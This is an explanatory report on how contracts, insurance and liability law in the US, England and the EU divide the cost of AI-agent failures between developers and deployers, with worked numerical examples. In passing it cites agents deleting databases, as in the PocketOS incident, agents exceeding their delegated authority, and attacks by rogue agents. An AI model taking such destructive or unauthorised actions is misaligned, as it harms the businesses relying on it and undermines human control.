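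Vendors that offer guarantees may face legal costs too. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025) warns that these programs often fall near the boundary between insurance and other regulated ways of sharing risk.

American Express does not say whether it would recover its payments from the agent's developer. But it reserves the right to suspend or limit purchases by agents, so a developer whose agent kept buying the wrong things might lose access to American Express cardholders.

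### An insurer that can still sue

A deployer's insurer can sue the developer to recover part of a loss. Suppose the deployer has full insurance at a flat price and its contract caps the developer's liability at $3 million. If the insurer recovers that amount after every failure, the developer spends $81,000 on safety. If it recovers after only half of them, the developer expects to pay $1.5 million per failure and spends nothing on safety.

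An insurer can protect this right with a clause such as "The policyholder will not waive the insurer's right to recover from the agent's developer." A developer could try to get around the clause by asking customers to name it as an insured on their policies, because an insurer generally can't sue a company for a loss it insures that company against. Lawsuits are also expensive, and a developer that expects to be sued may be slower to share the records that explain the failure.

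Insuring both the vendor and its customer can have a similar effect. Fortune reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policies cover vendors and their customers. An insurer that covered both sides of the same accident would gain little by suing the vendor, since it would also be covering the vendor's liability. The vendor's incentive to invest in safety would then have to come from its retention and its premium.

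### Terms that require precautions

Liability for losses gives a vendor little incentive to invest in safety if the vendor cannot pay. Suppose a vendor with $1 million in assets has a contract that requires $150,000 of specified testing and monitoring, and the customer pays nothing until an auditor confirms the work. If the contract is worth enough to the vendor, it will do the work, and the probability of a failure falls from 10% to 4.7%. Requirements like this also have an advantage over liability when victims are unlikely to sue or nobody could prove the cause of the loss.

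Payment after a loss has a different advantage: it lets the developer, who usually knows the product best, choose the precautions. If half of the required tests are useless, the same $150,000 reduces the probability of a loss only to 6.9%. The vendor still gets paid, so it has no reason to replace the useless tests with better ones.

Mayer Brown proposes a conduct warranty that a vendor's agents will keep to a written "delegation of authority", which sets out what they may do and when they must ask a person. The parties can check logs to see whether an agent complied, whereas they could easily disagree about whether a developer tested "carefully". The warranty needs its own remedy, because if the usual liability cap covers a breach, the developer has no more money at risk. For example, a contract could raise the cap tenfold if the developer skips a promised test.

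Audit rights let the customer check such promises. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) says standard software contracts typically let the vendor audit the customer, but not vice versa. Mayer Brown recommends access to logs, model versions, test results and records of the tools the agents used.

The usual compromise, according to ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses*, is much narrower and allows one audit a year, covering security and how the supplier uses the customer's data. The audit excludes the model's design unless there is evidence of a breach. A developer could pass every year without anyone checking whether its agent deletes databases.

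ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists audit rights and incident reporting among the clauses that are becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for invented answers among those still in dispute. Suppliers therefore seem more willing to accept duties than to pay for failures, perhaps because narrow duties cost them less.

Incident reporting can warn customers about a fault before it causes a second loss. But a report may become evidence against the developer, which gives the developer a reason to define "incident" narrowly. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymized database modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system. The database would reduce that risk but make it harder for customers to tell which developer to avoid.

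A clause on model changes could require the vendor to give 14 days' notice and keep the old version available while the customer repeats its tests. The clause would need an exception for urgent safety fixes. A vendor could comply by sending so many vague notices that nobody reads them, and it can't warn customers about a change that its model provider has not announced.

Access to logs is most useful if someone can act on them in time. Xu and colleagues tested controls that intervene when the loss they are likely to prevent exceeds the cost of intervening. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, these controls reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The researchers assigned the losses by rule because no suitable claims history exists, so real savings could differ. They argue that stopping the agent can prevent a loss that even an accurate premium would only transfer.

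### Why deployers should bear some of the risk

Unlimited liability gives a small vendor hardly any more reason to be careful than a cap equal to its assets would, but it may deter investors and insurers. A cap close to what the vendor can pay therefore reduces safety only slightly, though caps based on fees are often far lower.

Unlimited liability might also keep useful agents off the market, because one shared flaw could bring $1 billion of claims at once, which few vendors could survive. The average cost is manageable with 100 customers. A fully liable developer in the example spends $1.24 million on safety and expects to pay $200,000 in claims, or about $14,400 per customer in total. A retailer that already pays $200,000 a year could probably afford that.

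Too little liability can slow adoption as well. Faegre Drinker argues that businesses may hesitate to rely on agents whose developers will not take responsibility for them, and that the time people spend checking the agents' work reduces the savings.

Leaving deployers with part of the loss also gives them a reason to take precautions that developers cannot take for them. Clifford Chance advises businesses to configure agents so that they cannot reach sensitive systems or take irreversible actions, and to require human review of important decisions.

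### Splitting a loss that both sides can prevent

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work to argue that when several parties can reduce a harm, those with nothing at stake tend to underinvest in doing so. Splitting the loss equally gives each party a stake but may not be the best solution.

Suppose the deployer in the $10 million example can halve the probability of a failure by spending $80,000 on restricted passwords and closer supervision. Both sides can pay whatever they owe, and the developer's accident curve is otherwise unchanged.

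| Who bears the $10 million loss | Developer's safety spending | Deployer spends $80,000 | Probability of failure | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $322,000 | No | 2% | $522,000 |
| Deployer | $0 | Yes | 5% | $580,000 |
| Each pays half | $45,000 | Yes | 4% | $525,000 |
| Developer, if the deployer took its precaution; otherwise the deployer | $183,000 | Yes | 2% | $463,000 |

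Splitting liability equally leads the deployer to take precautions, but it weakens the developer's incentive so much that the total cost is slightly higher than if the developer paid for everything. Making the developer's liability depend on the deployer's precautions, as Shavell proposed for careless victims, avoids that problem and has the lowest total cost.

If the developer could pay only $3 million, it would spend nothing even under that rule, because the deployer's precaution halves what the developer's own spending achieves. If it also had to insure the other $7 million, at a premium that reflected half of any change in the expected insured loss, it would spend about $97,000, and the total expected cost would be $485,000.

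Mayer Brown suggests an indemnity that resembles this rule. The vendor would cover third-party claims when its agent exceeds its authority, unless the customer configured the agent wrongly, supplied bad data or approved the action. Under such a clause, the two sides in the PocketOS incident might have argued over whether leaving a powerful token in an unrelated file counts as wrong configuration. They would need logs to settle that argument, and *Delegation Rights* would also hold the agent's provider responsible for failing to keep the required logs.

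The exception for approved actions is easy to abuse. A developer could design an agent to ask for approval so often that a clerk who gets 500 requests a day stops reading them, and each approval would still move the risk to the deployer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a related criticism, that the person who approves the last step is exposed while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. A contract could limit the abuse by disregarding any approval where the agent's request misdescribed the action or omitted that it was irreversible.

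## Laws that limit contracting out of liability

A developer usually writes the first draft of its contracts, so it can leave out most of the terms a customer would want. But no contract can take away the claims of people who never agreed to it, and many legal systems don't let a company exclude liability to its own customers for fraud, gross negligence or personal injury. These rules help determine who can make a developer pay, but most of them let the developer recover the money from somebody else afterwards.

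### Gross negligence in New York, injury in England

New York's highest court applied the state's rule in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992). An alarm company had failed to alert the fire department to a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper, and its contract limited its liability. The court held that such terms do not protect a company from its own gross negligence, meaning conduct that shows reckless indifference to the rights of others. The rule also applies to a cap that leaves the customer with only a nominal sum. A vendor whose contract is under New York law is therefore subject to an exception like OpenAI's even if the contract doesn't include one. A $600 cap would look nominal against almost any serious loss, but a $200,000 cap might not, even against a loss of $10 million.

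A vendor can still pass on to a deployer what it owes outsiders. The same court held in *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk* (1985) that an indemnity is void only to the extent that it covers harm a company caused intentionally. If a vendor's gross negligence causes its AI agent to injure a visitor, the vendor must pay the visitor but may recover the money from a deployer that clearly promised to cover such claims.

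In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from excluding or limiting by contract its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A limit on liability for other losses caused by negligence must be reasonable. If the limit is a fixed sum, the court considers what resources the business could expect to have and how far it could have insured itself. A wealthy developer would therefore find a low cap harder to justify than a start-up would, although English courts are reluctant to rewrite a deal between two large companies.

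The English rule on injuries doesn't prevent indemnities between businesses either. In *Thompson v. T. Lohan* (1987), a company had hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The company was liable to his widow, but the Court of Appeal let it recover the money from the customer, because the contract made the customer responsible for the driver. Supplying an AI agent is similar to hiring out an excavator with a driver, because the customer directs the work but the supplier chose and trained the driver or agent that does it.

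### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The lawsuit that seeks to keep OpenAI's agents out of other companies' systems relies on this law. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that no one could have foreseen it, or that other parties were at fault. The law makes claims against both developers and deployers somewhat easier to win, but it leaves them free to divide the cost by contract.

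California also voids contract terms that exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this rule covers limits on damages for willful injury as well as complete exclusions. The rule does little to deter careless training, because a developer whose agent deletes a database rarely intended the harm.

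### Software becomes a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that companies first put on the EU market, or into service, after December 8, 2026. It requires member states to make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it explicitly counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's introductory text also counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

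A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product may change as it learns. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It cannot do so if the defect came from software updates under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This exception matters for agents because a developer can replace the model long after a customer has bought the product.

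The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. If these rules raised the share of €1 million injury claims that succeed from 20% to 60%, a developer's expected payment per claim would rise from €200,000 to €600,000.

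A developer has a defense if scientific knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the developer still controlled the product. Developers will probably use this defense often, because much about large models remains unexplained. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, so a developer, unlike the seller of a company, gains nothing by choosing not to look for defects. Member states can remove the defense for some products.

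### Which losses count

Only individuals, organizations acting for them, and insurers that have paid them can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. It covers financial losses only if they result from one of these kinds of damage.

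| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A technician's injuries in the flooded laboratory | Yes | Personal injury |
| The technician's own laptop, used at work and at home | Yes | Not exclusively for work |
| Family photos that an agent deletes from a home computer | Yes | Personal data |
| The laboratory company's $10 million of equipment | No | A company's property |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | A company's data |
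| The retailer's lost profits after its order system fails | No | A company's financial loss |
| A traveler's extra costs after a rental booking disappears | No | Financial loss without injury or damage to the traveler's property or data |

The directive therefore does not cover most of the losses that deployers worry about, and a developer can still cap its liability for them as far as national law allows. The directive applies different standards to property and data. If a freelance photographer keeps family pictures and clients' pictures on one laptop, the directive covers the laptop but not the clients' pictures.

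Harm during testing may also fall outside the Product Liability Directive, because a company is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should be responsible for such incidents, including the gaps that remain since the EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Hugging Face would have had no claim under the Product Liability Directive in any case, because it is a company.

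### Recourse between companies

For covered losses, no contract or national law can limit what the injured person recovers. A model provider can be liable alongside the agent vendor if its model is a defective component of the vendor's product, and the injured person can recover the full amount from either. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorized representative in the EU are liable too. A health insurer that has paid for the injured person's treatment can take over that person's claim, and no contractual cap can reduce it.

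The ban protects only the injured person. Under national law, a company that has paid can seek the money from the others that were liable. Suppose the technician wins €2 million from the vendor, whose contract caps its model provider's liability at €50,000. If national law enforces the cap, the provider pays 2.5% of the award. If the technician sues the provider instead, the provider owes the full €2 million and bears the loss if the vendor cannot repay it.

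The directive's one specific rule about these contracts lets a manufacturer waive recourse in advance against the maker of a software component in its product, if that maker was a small company when it put the component on the market. The directive doesn't expressly forbid such waivers for larger companies, so a large model provider's cap on its liability to its vendors may well survive. Lawyers could still argue that the rule implies larger companies aren't entitled to these waivers.

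A developer can also use an indemnity to recover from the deployer, if national law permits it. The developer has good reason to ask for one, because the deployer's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the technician. Insurance is another option, since the directive neither requires nor forbids it. If every liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a separate scheme but do not have to.

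### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would restrict contracts between developers and deployers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. In late August 2026, the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk still listed its status as introduced. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care in design or warnings, for breaking an express warranty and for selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Victims would not need a contract with the developer to sue. The bill defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so it covers the business losses that the European directive leaves out.

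Section 201 would make a term in a developer's contract with a deployer unenforceable if it "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability". The rule would also cover terms and conditions, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary describes as contracts with consumers. The wording about forums could make the arbitration clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI use unenforceable. Disclaimers and liability caps could also be unenforceable, but the bill does not define an unreasonable limit. A court might uphold a cap that a bank negotiated in return for a discount but reject the same cap in standard terms that a small retailer accepted with a click.

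Even an uncertain rule could affect safety spending. Suppose courts struck down half of all caps like the retailer's $200,000 one, and the retailer could prove its $10 million claim. The developer would then expect to pay $5.1 million per failure on average. On the accident curve used earlier, a developer with one such customer would spend about $187,000 on safety instead of nothing, and the probability of a failure would fall from 10% to 3.9%.

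However, the bill may not give the retailer its own federal claim. The bill's definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section on who can sue lists only federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. So a business might have to sue under state law and use Section 201 to challenge the cap.

If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. The deployer could then seek indemnification from the developer, but this right would be worth little if the developer is insolvent. Deployers would therefore have reason to avoid developers with few assets, or to insist that they carry insurance.

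The bill is less clear about indemnities that deployers give developers. A developer could argue that such an indemnity only determines who pays in the end and does not limit its liability to the victim. A deployer could reply that shifting the whole cost has the same effect as a limit. Adding a sentence to the bill that voids indemnities for the developer's own share of the fault would settle this. The bill does not mention insurance, so developers could still insure against the new claims.

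### The SAFE AI Act and other drafts

A discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026, and the draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it one of the two strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far.

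This would most help a victim like Hugging Face, and it would also increase pressure on model providers. A developer could still ask deployers to indemnify it unless the final law forbids that, but a case like Hugging Face's would have no deployer to ask.

The sponsors also want safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Civil penalties do not depend on a victim having the money or will to sue, and insurance policies often exclude them.

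Other members of Congress have made similar proposals. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties had called a week earlier for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

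### Passing the cost on in the price

A developer that becomes liable under any of these laws can raise its price, which passes the average cost to customers but does not remove the incentive to be careful. In the example of a $10 million failure, a fully liable developer that spends the efficient amount on safety needs an extra $522,000 to cover that spending and expected claims. A rival that spends nothing on safety needs an extra $1 million. The safer developer can therefore charge less, even if customers know nothing about either company's testing.

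An indemnity removes that advantage because, if the deployer has promised to cover the loss, neither developer has to include it in the price. The deployer then has to work out for itself which agent is safer. Insurance preserves the price difference only as far as premiums reflect each developer's risk. A law that bans liability caps but allows indemnities and flat-rate insurance might therefore compensate more victims without making agents much safer.

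### A narrow insurance mandate

Liability that contracts cannot exclude has little effect on a company that cannot pay, which is one argument for making insurance compulsory. Trout favors requiring a few leading developers to carry a large amount of cover for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout rejects a mandate for modest cover against all kinds of AI losses because it would mostly cover routine failures, which customers already press developers to prevent.

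Ideally, a single mutual insurer would provide this cover. The mandate would bar "pure captives", because a developer could otherwise comply by paying premiums to its own subsidiary. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would pay $4 billion, so each would have good reason to inspect the others. But the careless member would pay only a fifth of the loss it caused, so the arrangement would improve safety only if inspections and premiums made up for that member's weaker incentive to take care.

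Trout thinks an insurance mandate works best with strict liability or a rule that makes one party exclusively liable. If the developer were exclusively liable, victims would know whom to sue, and the developer's insurer would have fewer disputes with other companies' insurers. An indemnity from deployers would undermine this by moving the cost back to companies the insurer does not inspect, so the law would need to ban such indemnities for catastrophic losses.

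### Weil's case for stronger liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil focuses more on what courts can do. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil considers strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, because these may be abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's main proposal is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. After a real catastrophe, the developer might be bankrupt or the courts might no longer function, so developers have to face liability before one happens.

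Suppose that for every 100 incidents that cost $10 million each, there is one that costs $100 billion, far more than the developer could pay. The catastrophe averages out to $1 billion for each smaller incident, and a court following Weil's approach could add about that much to the $10 million award. The developer would then face a large bill after the first smaller incident, while it could still change its practices.

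The US Constitution may not allow an award of that size. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Nine times the $10 million compensation is $90 million, or 9% of what this example requires. If a court did make the award, the developer would have trouble passing it to an insurer, because New York and California do not allow insurance for punitive damages. The ban on insurance preserves a wealthy developer's incentive, but it leaves victims of a small developer with nothing extra to collect.

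Weil also considers compulsory liability insurance, so the two proposals overlap. But Trout relies more on an insurer to prevent the catastrophe, while Weil relies more on the developer's fear of having to pay damages.

### Objections to relying on insurers

Both approaches require somebody to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. An insurer that puts the chance of a $20 billion loss at one in 1,000 a year would charge $20 million, ignoring expenses and profit. At one in 20, it would charge $1 billion. Safety research that cost $50 million and halved the risk for a year would save the developer $10 million in premiums under the first estimate and $500 million under the second, so an estimate that was too low could lead the developer to skip research that was well worth the money. Trout cites insurers' experience with nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks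 as evidence that they can price catastrophes. But a jury setting the punitive damages Weil proposes would have to make a similar estimate, probably with less expertise.

Another objection is that insurance might displace direct regulation, because legislators could treat an insurance mandate as a reason not to set safety rules. Trout points out that insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter regulation of their customers, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. But insurers also save money when a legislature makes it harder for victims to sue, so they could lobby for either.

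A mandate could also turn the insurer into a regulator. If the law required cover before release and only one insurer sold it, that insurer could effectively ban a model by refusing to cover it. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the government a similar power by requiring government approval before release. A mutual insurer would have more money at stake than a government agency, but it would belong to the companies whose models it approved, and they might be lenient with one another and strict with a new competitor. It would also have no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit, because an insurer with a $20 billion limit would pay the same for a $20 billion disaster as for a $200 billion one.
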